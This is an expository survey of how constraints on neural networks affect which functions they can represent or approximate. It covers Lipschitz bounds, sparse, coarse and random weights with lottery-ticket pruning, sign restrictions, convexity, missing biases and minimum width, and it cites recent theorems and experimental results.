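Their early experiments showed a large gap. They trained networks with limited spectral norms to form cones of slope 1 in many dimensions, a task on which a perfect network scores 1. FullSort, in the last row, sorts a whole layer at once:

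| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Goujon (2026), in *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks*, proved that ReLU networks whose layers all have spectral norm at most 1 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily closely on any bounded region, with any number of inputs and outputs. The proof is computer-checked. Results like those above had suggested that these networks could not come close to many 1-Lipschitz functions. No network of this kind represents |x| exactly, whatever its size, but such networks can approximate it arbitrarily closely on any bounded region.

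Goujon's construction loses little slope because it works in many small steps. For a finite set of sample inputs, the network starts with the pair (x, 0) and gradually turns it into (0, f(x)). With J steps, each one turns the pair by 90/J degrees and shrinks it by the cosine of that angle. The overall factor is

cos(90°/J)^J,

which is 0.88 for 10 steps, 0.988 for 100 and 0.9988 for 1,000. Between the samples the error stays small, because both the network and f are 1-Lipschitz. Each step itself takes many layers, which rotate the data, clip one coordinate and rotate back. The theorem sets no limit on width or depth, and it doesn't show that training can find such networks.

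Rotations preserve ordinary distances but not row sums, and the result fails for row-sum limits. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (2022) proves that ReLU networks whose layers have row sums of at most 1 can't approximate all the functions that are 1-Lipschitz in the matching norm. It also proves that learned activation functions with three linear pieces do as well as any that act on each neuron separately. For ordinary distances, *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with skip connections can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output.

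The difficulty comes from limiting every layer separately. *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (2020) shows that ReLU networks can approximate every function with a given Lipschitz constant if that limit applies only to the network as a whole. But checking a limit for the whole network is much harder than checking one for each layer.

### Classifiers keep their decision boundaries

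A 1-Lipschitz network can't compute 2x, which is a limitation if the task is to predict a number. For classification, *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) points out that the constraint need not change the network's decisions. If a network g has Lipschitz constant L, then g/L is 1-Lipschitz. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of an output or which of several outputs is largest, so g/L makes the same decisions as g.

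In a ReLU network, this can be done layer by layer without changing the width. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm, and each bias by the product of the norms up to and including that layer, gives every layer a spectral norm of 1 and divides the output by a positive constant. This leaves the decision boundary unchanged, so the constraint excludes no decision boundaries, even though it excludes the function |x|.

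Béthune and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning the labels in CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and training a 1-Lipschitz network on the relabelled images. The network reached 99.96 per cent accuracy on the training images, so the constraint did not stop it from fitting arbitrary labels.

Scale still matters for the training loss. The standard loss rewards large outputs, which a 1-Lipschitz network can't produce for inputs that lie close together. Béthune and colleagues therefore multiply the outputs by a constant, called the temperature, inside the loss. They attribute part of the poor accuracy that others had reported to its default value of 1. With a better value, a small 1-Lipschitz network correctly classified 88.2 per cent of new images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

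Dividing the output by L doesn't make a classifier more robust. If f is 1-Lipschitz, an attacker must move the input x by at least |f(x)| to change the sign of the output. With L = 1,000, an output of 50 becomes 0.05 after division, so the guaranteed distance is 0.05. A larger guarantee requires training a different function.

### Transformers with enforced limits

Ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Its scores multiply one token's vector by another's, so they grow with the square of the input's size, and the softmax can switch between tokens more abruptly as the input grows. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the architecture to obtain a finite bound. They removed the normalisation layers, reduced the attention scores and replaced each skip connection with a weighted average. They also limited a rescaled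 spectral norm of each weight matrix after every training step.

They trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text and measured how often the model's top prediction for the next token was right:

| Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (standard model) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.280 |
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.047 |
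| 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.567 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.280 |

A sensitivity bound of 10 nearly halved the model's accuracy. Matching the standard model's accuracy required four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. The true sensitivity is probably far lower, because the bound assumes the worst case in every layer. In a test on 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model.

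Small models did better. A transformer with a bound below 2, trained on Shakespeare's text, predicted 60 per cent of tokens correctly. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published model that may not have been well tuned. Newhouse and colleagues also compared two small image classifiers that both reached about 45 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under attack, accuracy fell more slowly in the network with a bound of 15.2 than in the one with a bound of 7,618.8.

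The drop to 21.2 per cent measures the effect of limiting every layer and training under that limit. It doesn't show that a bound of 10 rules out better predictions. Dividing the outputs of the last model in the table by 10²⁶³ would lower its bound to 10 and, in exact arithmetic, leave all its top predictions unchanged. But the model would then give almost the same probability to every token, so its loss would be far worse.

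## Can weights be sparse, coarse or random if the network is made larger?

In most cases they can, but the necessary increase in size varies greatly. Sparse weights usually require more width, and coarse weights more depth. With frozen random weights, the increase can range from a logarithmic factor to a squaring of the width, depending on what the designer may still adjust. Some larger networks can represent every function lost to the constraint exactly, while others can only approximate those functions to any desired accuracy.

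### Buying zeros with width or depth

Requiring even one weight to be zero prevents a ReLU network of fixed size from representing some functions it otherwise could. A larger network can meet much stricter requirements and still represent every function the small one could. For example, the network with layers of 784, 100 and 10 neurons has 79,400 weights. Adding 900 hidden neurons whose weights are all zero makes the hidden layer ten times as wide without changing the function. The network then has 794,000 weights, at least 90 per cent of which are zero.

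If a rule limits how many inputs each neuron may have, extra layers can make up for it. Suppose the limit is four, and the target neuron adds up 784 weighted inputs. The first layer forms 196 sums of four weighted inputs each. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, a pair of neurons can pass on a sum of either sign. Each later layer adds these sums two at a time, which takes four inputs because each sum arrives from a pair of neurons. The number of sums falls to 98, 49, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1, so nine layers compute exactly the same sum as the original layer.

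### Deleting weights from a random network

A much harsher rule freezes every weight at a random value and lets the designer do nothing but delete. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, found that this can still produce a good image classifier. Inside a random Wide ResNet-50, a large image network, they found a subnetwork that matched a smaller trained network, ResNet-34, on the ImageNet test without any training of its weights. Researchers call such a subnetwork a strong lottery ticket. (An ordinary lottery ticket is a subnetwork that still needs training.)

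Deleting weights from a network with n random weights can produce at most 2ⁿ subnetworks, so they can't represent every function of even a tiny network with adjustable weights and can only approximate some of them. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) shows that a sufficiently wide random ReLU network, twice as deep as the target, very probably contains a subnetwork that closely approximates any target network whose weights stay within certain bounds. Since ReLU networks are universal approximators, subnetworks of random ReLU networks are too, provided the random networks can be made as large as needed.

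Malach and colleagues approximated each target weight with two random neurons whose weights happened to be close to the values needed. Such neurons are rare, so the random network has to be very large. For a target network with two layers of 100 neurons, an error of 0.01 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, their bound is about 4 × 10¹⁷ neurons in each added layer.

### Building one weight from random numbers

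Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced this to a logarithmic overhead by adding up several random numbers instead of looking for a single good one. Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and the random numbers are

0.83, −0.61, 0.29, −0.33, 0.41, −0.12.

The nearest single number to 0.37 is 0.41, which is off by 0.04, but 0.29 − 0.33 + 0.41 is exactly 0.37. Six numbers have 64 subsets, and each extra number doubles that, so twenty have more than a million. The error of the closest subset sum therefore shrinks exponentially as numbers are added. George Lueker proved in 1998 that on the order of log(1/ε) random numbers are very probably enough for every target between −½ and ½ to be within ε of some subset's sum. Drawing random numbers until a single one is that close to a given target takes about 1/ε draws.

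In a ReLU network, the random numbers are products of two weights. Let x be the input that the target multiplies by w, and let hidden neuron i have incoming weight aᵢ and outgoing weight bᵢ. The neuron adds aᵢbᵢx to the output when x and aᵢ have the same sign, and nothing otherwise. The designer therefore solves two subset-sum problems, one for the neurons with positive aᵢ and one for those with negative aᵢ, and in each group keeps neurons whose products add up to about w.

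This puts an extra hidden layer in front of each target layer, which doubles the depth. The same hidden neurons can serve every neuron in the target layer, because the connections to each of them have their own random weights and the designer can delete them separately. For a target of width d and depth l, Pensia and colleagues need a width of

C·d·log(dl/ε),

where C is a constant and ε also stands for the allowed chance of failure. For the same small target as before, the full formula gives about 1,450 neurons times C. The theorem assumes that no target layer can lengthen a vector.

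Little improvement is possible, because the choice to keep or delete a weight supplies only one bit. Specifying d² target weights to accuracy ε takes on the order of d²·log(1/ε) bits, so the random network needs at least about that many weights. Pensia and colleagues used this argument to prove that a random network with one hidden layer needs a width on the order of d·log(1/ε).

At the same time, Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, reached a logarithmic number of neurons per target weight by a different method. They build each weight as a sum of progressively smaller pieces, as in 0.375 = ¼ + ⅛. Small pieces are rare among uniformly distributed random numbers, so they draw the random weights from a distribution that favours values near zero. Their proof removes the earlier limits on the norms of the target's layers, but deep targets then need more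 neurons.

Pensia and colleagues also tried the subset-sum step on a trained network with 397,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. They replaced each weight with a sum of numbers chosen from about 21 random ones. Accuracy stayed at 97.19 per cent, but finding these sums took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

With weights on a grid, the match can be exact. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, assume that target and random weights are both multiples of a step δ between −1 and 1. If the designer tolerates an error of Δ steps, the overhead is proportional to

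log((1/δ + 1)/(Δ + 1)).

With Δ = 0, the subnetwork reproduces the target exactly with a size overhead of log(1/δ + 1), which is about the number of bits in each weight. If the grid becomes finer while the tolerated error ε = Δδ stays fixed, the formula approaches the earlier log(1/ε). Kumar and colleagues solved enough subset-sum problems for a network of 25 million 8-bit weights in about 33 minutes on an ordinary processor, running them one at a time.

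### Deleting whole neurons costs far more

Zeros scattered through a weight matrix do little for hardware efficiency, so engineers often prefer to delete whole neurons. Deleting neurons gives much less control over the function a random network computes than deleting individual weights does. Removing one of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights changes the direction of its fold (the boundary where its output becomes nonzero), whereas removing the neuron only eliminates the fold. To match a target, the surviving neurons must therefore include one whose fold already lies almost exactly where the target's does, and the folds of the others must nearly cancel.

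Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026), in *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, worked out the price for the simplest possible target, one ReLU neuron without a bias. If the random network has one hidden layer and normally distributed weights, deleting neurons requires a width of at least the order of

√d·log d/ε,

where d is the number of inputs. Deleting single weights requires only about d·log(d/ε). Tightening the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the first bound by 100, but it adds only a fixed multiple of d to the second. In a deep network this matters a great deal, because small errors accumulate from layer to layer and each layer has to be very accurate.

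### Finding the subnetwork

The subset-sum proofs assume the target is already known, so they don't show how to learn it. Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can find the best subnetwork for every data distribution.

In practice, researchers often use edge-popup, the method of Ramanujan and colleagues. It gives every weight a score, keeps only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and trains the scores while the weights stay frozen. The designer has to choose in advance what share of each layer's weights to keep. *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) removes this choice by adding one dummy score for every real one and keeping the top half of the combined list. Any number of weights can then be kept, so every subnetwork remains possible.

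They tested both methods on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, with three random hidden layers of 256 neurons:

| Method | Requested sparsity | Actual sparsity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| edge-popup | 90% | 90.0% | 77.7% |
| edge-popup | 95% | 95.0% | 60.6% |
| double-scoring | 90% | 81.3% | 82.7% |
| double-scoring | 95% | 90.0% | 78.0% |

Double-scoring looks much better at the same requested sparsity, but it deletes fewer weights than requested. At an actual sparsity of 90 per cent, the two methods' results are nearly the same, at 78.0 and 77.7 per cent. The benefit shown here is that double-scoring doesn't require tuning each layer's sparsity.

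### Random attention heads

Deleting weights also works for attention, without extra layers. Deleting entries from one random matrix can't approximate an arbitrary query matrix, because each entry can only keep its random value or become zero. But attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, so it is enough to approximate the product. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) treats the two random matrices as two layers with no activation function between them and builds each entry of the target product as a subset sum. The same method works for the value and output matrices.

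For H heads and token vectors of length d, the queries and keys in each random head need on the order of d·log(H·d^(3/2)/ε) dimensions to reach an error of ε. For GPT-2 small, which has 12 heads and 768-entry vectors, the full formula with an error of 0.01 gives about 22,000 dimensions per head, times an unspecified constant. The model itself uses 64. Otsuka and colleagues extend the theorem to whole transformers without normalisation layers.

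On a small synthetic task, the error fell roughly as 0.8·e^(−0.06n) for heads of dimension n, halving with about every 12 extra dimensions. The proof requires random query and key weights n^(1/4) times as large as usual, or about 2.8 times in GPT-2. With this scaling, the subnetworks that edge-popup found in random GPT-2 models had lower losses on Wikipedia text, closer to those of trained models.

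In earlier work on translation, *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) repeatedly used a single layer of random weights, deleting different weights each time. With trained word embeddings, the resulting network reached 98 and 92 per cent of the translation scores of two trained transformers.

### Random weights with trained biases or gains

A designer can also keep all the random weights, instead of deleting some, and train only the biases. A large negative bias switches a ReLU neuron off for all inputs in a bounded region, so biases can at least select neurons from a random pool. Ezekiel Williams and colleagues proved in 2025 that a wide enough random network with trained biases can, with high probability, approximate any continuous function on a bounded region.

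A network in which only the biases can change needs many of them to represent every function that another architecture can. For example, the ReLU network with layers of 784, 100 and 10 units has a functional dimension of 79,410. The functional dimension of a bias-only network is at most its number of biases, so it would need at least 79,410 biases to represent all the same functions, and might need more.

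The trained gains and biases of normalisation layers can together reproduce a weight matrix exactly. Put n random neurons between d inputs and d outputs. Let neuron k have incoming weights bₖ, outgoing weights aₖ and gain γₖ, and choose biases large enough to keep every neuron on throughout a bounded region. ReLU then has no effect, and apart from a constant that the next biases can remove, the outputs are

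(γ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + γ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + … + γₙaₙbₙᵀ)x.

To make the bracket equal a given d-by-d matrix, we solve d² linear equations for the n gains. With n = d² and almost any random weights, there is exactly one solution. Replacing a layer of 100 neurons therefore requires 10,000 random neurons, with as many trained gains as the original matrix had entries. Angeliki Giannou and colleagues proved in 2023 that squaring the width in this way is enough to reconstruct whole ReLU networks by training only normalisation parameters.

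### Recurrent networks that preserve length

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of hidden values:

hₜ = ReLU(W·hₜ₋₁ + F·xₜ + b).

Some designers require W to be unitary (for real numbers, orthogonal), so multiplying by it never changes a vector's length. This keeps signals from fading or exploding over long sequences, but it also seems to rule out functions in which old inputs gradually fade. With one hidden unit, for example, W can only be 1 or −1, so the network can't compute hₜ = ReLU(0.6hₜ₋₁ + xₜ).

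A second hidden unit solves the problem. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and h starts at zero, h never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. The orthogonal matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) then works if the second unit has a bias of −2 and no direct input. That unit receives at most 0.8 × 2.5 − 2 = 0, so it always outputs zero, and the first unit receives 0.6hₜ₋₁ + xₜ, as required. The matrix preserves the length of the hidden state, but the ReLU discards the part that goes to the second unit.

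Melikasadat Emami and colleagues proved in 2019 that a unitary ReLU network with at most twice as many hidden units can exactly match any contractive one, meaning one whose matrix W shortens every vector. The construction requires an activation function that is constant over some range, which a sigmoid is not. They also proved that with certain smooth activation functions, no number of extra units is enough.

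### Replacing a residual matrix with the identity

A skip connection usually adds a layer's input x to the layer's output, but a designer could have it add xW instead, for any matrix W. Karbevski and Mijoski's theorem shows that if W is fixed to the identity, an MLP of the same width usually can't make up for the lost freedom to choose W.

Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, proved that a transformer with identity skip connections can exactly match one with free residual matrices, using at most four times the depth and twice the width. The proof covers transformers without normalisation.

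The new model assembles the result in the extra half of its width, which starts empty. One layer computes xW with pairs of ReLU neurons and writes it into the extra half. The next layer runs the original attention on x and adds the output to that half, then adds the output of the original MLP. Two more layers can copy the result over x and clear the extra half for the next block. Doubling the width quadruples the size of each matrix, and replacing each layer with four quadruples the number of layers, so at the limits of the theorem the new model has about 16 times as many parameters.

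### Coarse weights

A network with n parameters of b bits each can compute at most 2^(bn) functions. For the 784-100-10 network with 8-bit parameters, the limit is 2^636,080. Because the limit is finite, limited precision excludes almost all functions from a network of any fixed size. The same count limits how much a network can memorise. Yu and colleagues show that fixed-precision transformers need roughly as many parameters as examples to memorise certain datasets.

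A larger network can represent more functions, and even very coarse weights can be enough for universal approximation. For example, if the only permitted weights are −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1, a chain of layers can multiply x by 0.375 by halving x repeatedly and adding x/4 and x/8 to a running total. Each further halving adds one binary digit of accuracy and requires one layer of four ReLU neurons, two for the halved input and two for the total. Several copies side by side act as a weight larger than 1. The extra network size needed for coarse weights therefore grows only slowly with the accuracy, as in Ding and colleagues' bound.

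Extra depth also helps when coarse weights are random. Kumar and colleagues recount that a first theorem in 2021 on deleting weights from random binary networks required a width proportional to 1/ε at twice the target's depth. A year later, Sreenivasan and colleagues reduced the width to the order of d·log²(dl/ε) by also letting the depth grow by a logarithmic factor.

However, the set of permitted values has to contain a fraction. If all weights and biases are whole numbers, every neuron outputs a whole number when the input is 1, so the network's error in approximating x/2 there is at least ½, whatever its size. A single adjustable scale on the output removes this limitation.

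Language models with ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or 1, also use scaling factors. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T, released in 2025, has about two billion parameters and uses one scaling factor for each ternary weight matrix in its linear layers. It performed about as well on standard tests as full-precision models of similar size. Ternary weights can therefore produce useful language models at that size, even though they exclude nearly all of the functions that full precision allows.

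### A task where one bit matters

*Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) describes a task where losing one bit of precision can make a one-layer transformer fail. The task is to decide whether two binary strings are identical. For every p, there is a string length of about 2p and a way of presenting the strings for which a one-layer transformer succeeds with p bits of fixed-point precision but not with p − 1.

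In their successful transformer, the numerator of the softmax average compares the first halves of the two strings and the denominator compares the second halves. The impossibility proof limits how much information one attention layer can carry from one string to the other. Earlier lower bounds of this kind apply to the product of the number of heads, their dimension and the bits of precision, which suggests that more heads could compensate for the lost bit. However, the theorem as informally stated does not limit the number of heads.

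The theorem limits the precision of both the weights and the arithmetic, and it covers only one layer. Chakrabarti and colleagues believe it helps explain why rounding hurts trained models. They cite the language model BERT-base, whose average score on a set of language tasks fell from 84.06 to 79.61 per cent with 8-bit activations. But a drop after rounding shows only that rounding made one set of weights worse. Other weights with the same precision might do better, and retraining at low precision often recovers some of the loss.

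### Whole-number weights can need more depth

When a network has to match a function exactly, coarse weights can also increase the number of layers it needs, however wide the layers are. The standard example is the maximum of several numbers. One hidden layer can find the larger of two:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b).

All the weights here are 1 or −1. To find the largest of more numbers, the network can compare them in pairs, keep the larger of each pair, and repeat until one is left. Each round takes one hidden layer, so five numbers take three. Christian Haase and colleagues proved in 2023 that networks with whole-number weights can't do it with fewer hidden layers.

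Mathematicians had conjectured that networks with real weights would need as many layers as those with whole-number weights. Bakaev and colleagues disproved this by constructing shallower networks, including one that finds the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers. According to Grillo and Montúfar, Averkov and colleagues extended the lower bounds on depth to rational weights in 2025. Their theorem covers only weights with certain denominators, and it gives a lower minimum depth than for whole-number weights.

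Rescaling the neurons in Bakaev and colleagues' network for the maximum of five numbers can make all the hidden-layer weights whole numbers, leaving only a final division by some whole number N. Two hidden layers with whole-number weights can therefore compute N times the maximum of five numbers, but not the maximum itself.

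## Which constraints exclude functions at every network size?

A constraint excludes functions at every network size if it gives each layer a property that composition preserves. Every permitted network then has that property, whatever its width or depth, and can't compute a function that lacks it. For example, networks with whole-number weights can't compute x/2, because each layer maps whole numbers to whole numbers.

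To rule out approximation as well, the property must hold for any limit of functions that have it. For example, a limit of functions that never decrease also never decreases. ReLU networks whose layers have spectral norms of at most 1 cannot compute |x| exactly, but they can approximate it arbitrarily closely, so no such property excludes |x|.

### Non-negative weights

Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* that networks with non-negative weights compute only functions whose output never falls when an input rises. This holds for any activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU or tanh, and for biases of either sign. When an input rises, no weighted sum in the first layer can fall, so no neuron's output can fall, and the same holds in every later layer.

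An ordinary function that isn't increasing is XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 if both or neither are. It rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 0), then falls back to 0 at (1, 1). An increasing network's output at (1, 1) is at least as large as at (1, 0), so its error at one of those points is at least ½, whatever its size. A single negative weight removes the obstacle:

XOR = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

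Engineers sometimes make a network's weights non-negative so that it can represent only increasing functions. A model of house prices, for example, should not predict a lower price for a larger house. Ideally the network could still represent every increasing function, but with ReLU it can represent only convex ones. A function is convex if its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. ReLU is convex, and adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, as does applying ReLU to one.

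*Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) gives √x as an example of a function that non-negative weights exclude. Suppose a convex function is within less than ⅛ of √x at 0 and at 1. At x = ¼ it lies on or below the line joining its values at 0 and 1, so it is less than ¼ + ⅛ = ⅜. But √¼ is ½, so the error at ¼ is more than ⅛. Every ReLU network with non-negative weights is convex, so it misses √x by at least ⅛ somewhere between 0 and 1.

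With two or more inputs, the networks can't even represent every function that is both increasing and convex. Raising one input can only switch neurons on, so it can't reduce the slope with respect to another input. The function max(x₁, x₂) breaks this rule, because its slope in x₁ drops from 1 to 0 when x₂ rises above x₁. *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proves that networks of every size have some average error on the unit square when approximating this function.

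### Recovering the other increasing functions

The convexity comes from ReLU being flat only on the left. Its mirror image, min(0, z) = −ReLU(−z), is flat on the right. Using one after the other produces a ramp that is flat on both sides:

ReLU(1 + min(0, αx)),

which is 0 up to x = −1/α and 1 from x = 0 onwards. As α grows, the ramp approaches a step. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that non-negative networks with three hidden layers can approximate every increasing function if the layers alternate between the two activations.

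Their proof orders a finite list of data points by target value. The first two hidden layers divide the input space so that each neuron in the third responds to exactly the points from a certain place in the order onwards. That neuron's output weight is the difference between the target value at that place and the one before it. These differences are never negative, so they are permitted weights.

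The same theorem has a surprising consequence for networks with only ReLU. Requiring every weight to be zero or negative, instead of zero or positive, lets a network with three hidden layers approximate every increasing function. For positive a and w,

−a·ReLU(−wx + b) = a·min(0, wx − b),

so two negative weights with a ReLU between them act like two positive weights with its mirror image between them. For example, min(x, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has two weights of −1. It is increasing but not convex, so no non-negative ReLU network can compute it.

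Even when a non-negative network can approximate a function, it may need far more neurons than an unconstrained one. Mikulincer and Reichman studied neurons that output 1 if their weighted sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. They found an increasing function of d inputs for which the number of neurons needed grows exponentially with a power of d if the weights are non-negative, but only polynomially with d if the weights are unconstrained.

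Sign limits also make training sensitive to the initial weights, so Sartor and colleagues built the restriction into the layer's formula instead. The layer computes W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b, where W⁺ holds the positive entries of an unrestricted matrix W and W⁻ the negative ones. Both terms are increasing, and each weight's sign determines whether it multiplies σ(x) or σ(−x). The mean squared error in predicting cars' fuel economy was 7.34, compared with 10.31 for non-negative weights with a sigmoid, an S-shaped activation that runs from 0 to 1. Another recent design scored 7.44, a difference well within the variation between runs. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) instead builds maximum and minimum operations into the architecture and proves that its networks can approximate every increasing function with bounded slopes.

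### Convex networks

An input-convex network requires non-negative weights except where they act directly on the inputs, either in the first layer or in connections that skip to later ones. Its output can therefore fall as an input rises, but the argument for convexity still holds. Designers use such networks when they need to find the input that gives the lowest output, because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. The exemption lets the network represent XOR, as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), but a network of any size still can't represent functions that aren't convex, such as −|x| and √x.

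With enough layers, no convex function is lost. ReLU networks compute functions made of flat pieces, and a convex function of this kind is the maximum of its pieces. If g is the maximum of the pieces so far and a is the next one, then

max(g, a) = a + ReLU(g − a).

This adds one piece per layer with one neuron, and its only negative weights act on the inputs. Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025), in *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks*, point out that nobody would build such a deep, narrow network in practice. They asked whether an input-convex network can represent every convex function that an unconstrained network of the same size can. With one hidden layer it can. With two hidden layers of two neurons, it can't represent

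ReLU(ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₁) − 1) + ReLU(2·ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ½).

This function is convex despite the weight of −1 on ReLU(x₁). Whenever the first outer neuron is active, the second is active too, and its weight of 2 more than offsets the −1.

The constraint can also require many more layers. Bakaev and colleagues proved that an input-convex network needs n − 1 hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers exactly, however wide it is. Brunck and colleagues proved in 2026 that, without the constraint, two hidden layers are enough to compute any function a ReLU network can compute, including this maximum for any n.

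### The same rule with different inputs

How much a sign rule excludes depends on how the data enter the network. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and the network receives 1 − x as a second input. The network can then produce −3x with a positive weight, as 3(1 − x) − 3. The first layer is in effect free of the constraint, so a non-negative ReLU network becomes an input-convex one. The table gives the functions of x that non-negative networks of unlimited size can approximate:

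| Activation | Input x | Inputs x and 1 − x |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | increasing and convex | all convex |
| ReLU and min(0, z) in alternate layers | all increasing | all continuous |

In the last case, the network can match any ReLU network exactly. It carries each hidden value h together with −h, so that a weight of −3 on h becomes a weight of 3 on −h. To keep both signs after a ReLU, it computes ReLU(z) from z and −ReLU(z) as min(0, −z). Large biases let values pass unchanged through layers that shouldn't affect them. The construction needs at most twice the width and twice as many hidden layers. Forbidding negative weights is therefore equivalent to allowing them in the bottom right of the table, if the network may grow, and restrictive everywhere else.

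### Networks without biases

Removing the biases from a ReLU network forces

f(λx) = λf(x) for every λ > 0.

If a ReLU network's biases are all zero, multiplying a layer's input by a positive λ multiplies its output by λ. The network's output is therefore 0 at the origin and changes at a constant rate along every ray from the origin. With one input, the network has one slope for positive x and one for negative x, so it cannot represent the constant 1 or ReLU(x − 1). *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) concludes that training must move the biases away from zero for almost any interesting target.

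Two hidden layers are enough to approximate every continuous function that scales in this way, but one is not, as Bamberger, Heckel and Krahmer (2023) explain in *Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural Networks*. For one hidden layer, the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z shows what goes wrong. It makes f(x) − f(−x) a linear function of x. If f is odd, meaning that f(−x) = −f(x), this difference is 2f(x), so f itself must be linear, a result that Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024) give in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*. The median of x₁, x₂ and 0 is odd and scales correctly, but isn't linear. It therefore needs a second hidden layer:

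median = ReLU(min(x₁, x₂)) − ReLU(−max(x₁, x₂)).

Adding a constant input of 1 to a ReLU network without biases completely removes the restriction. The weights on that input act as the first layer's biases, and one extra neuron per hidden layer can pass the 1 on to later layers, since ReLU(1) = 1. The output still scales if all the inputs are scaled together, but the constant input stays at 1, so the output need not scale with the other inputs.

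Removing biases affects other activations differently. A tanh network without biases computes an odd function at every depth, so it can't approximate x² or a nonzero constant. The sigmoid s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is a shifted and rescaled tanh, so with biases, sigmoid and tanh networks can represent the same functions. Without biases they differ, because s(0) = ½ and a sigmoid neuron with zero weights therefore supplies a constant that the next layer can use as a bias. In a network with two hidden layers, the first can output this constant along with s(xᵢ) for each input xᵢ, which loses no information, and the second then works like an ordinary layer with biases. Sigmoid networks with two hidden layers are therefore universal approximators even without biases.

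### Cut paths and narrow layers

Deleting every path from an input to the output makes the output independent of that input. In the ReLU network with layers of 784, 100 and 10 neurons, deleting the 100 weights that leave one pixel, or 0.13 per cent of the total, is enough to do this. Adding neurons or layers after the deleted weights cannot restore the output's dependence on that pixel. Setting a much larger share of weights to zero can be harmless if the network may grow and some path from every input to the output remains, as in the network whose neurons each have only four inputs.

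A first layer with fewer neurons than the network has inputs has a similar effect. Its weight matrix M sends some nonzero direction to zero, so moving the input in that direction doesn't change the output. *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* (Kim, Min and Park, 2023) writes such a network as g(Mx) and notes that it can't approximate the squared length of x, which grows in every direction. A deleted input is the special case where M has a column of zeros. For images with 784 pixels and a first hidden layer of 100 neurons, the output is constant along at least 684 independent directions, however many layers follow. Training can change which directions these are, so the restriction may matter little if the images hardly vary along them.

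The width needed depends on how one measures the error. For functions with d inputs (at least two) and one output on a bounded region, Kim and colleagues proved that d is the minimum width at which ReLU networks of unrestricted depth can make the average error as small as desired. Making the largest error that small takes width d + 1, according to the survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026). *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) proves that every continuous, increasing activation requires width at least d + 1. With two inputs, for example, a network of width 2 can't approximate a function that is 0 at a point and 1 on a circle around it.

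The required width also depends on the activation function. With one input and two outputs, ReLU networks need width 3 to make the largest error small. Park, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation* that width 2 is enough if neurons may also use a threshold function, which jumps from 0 to 1.

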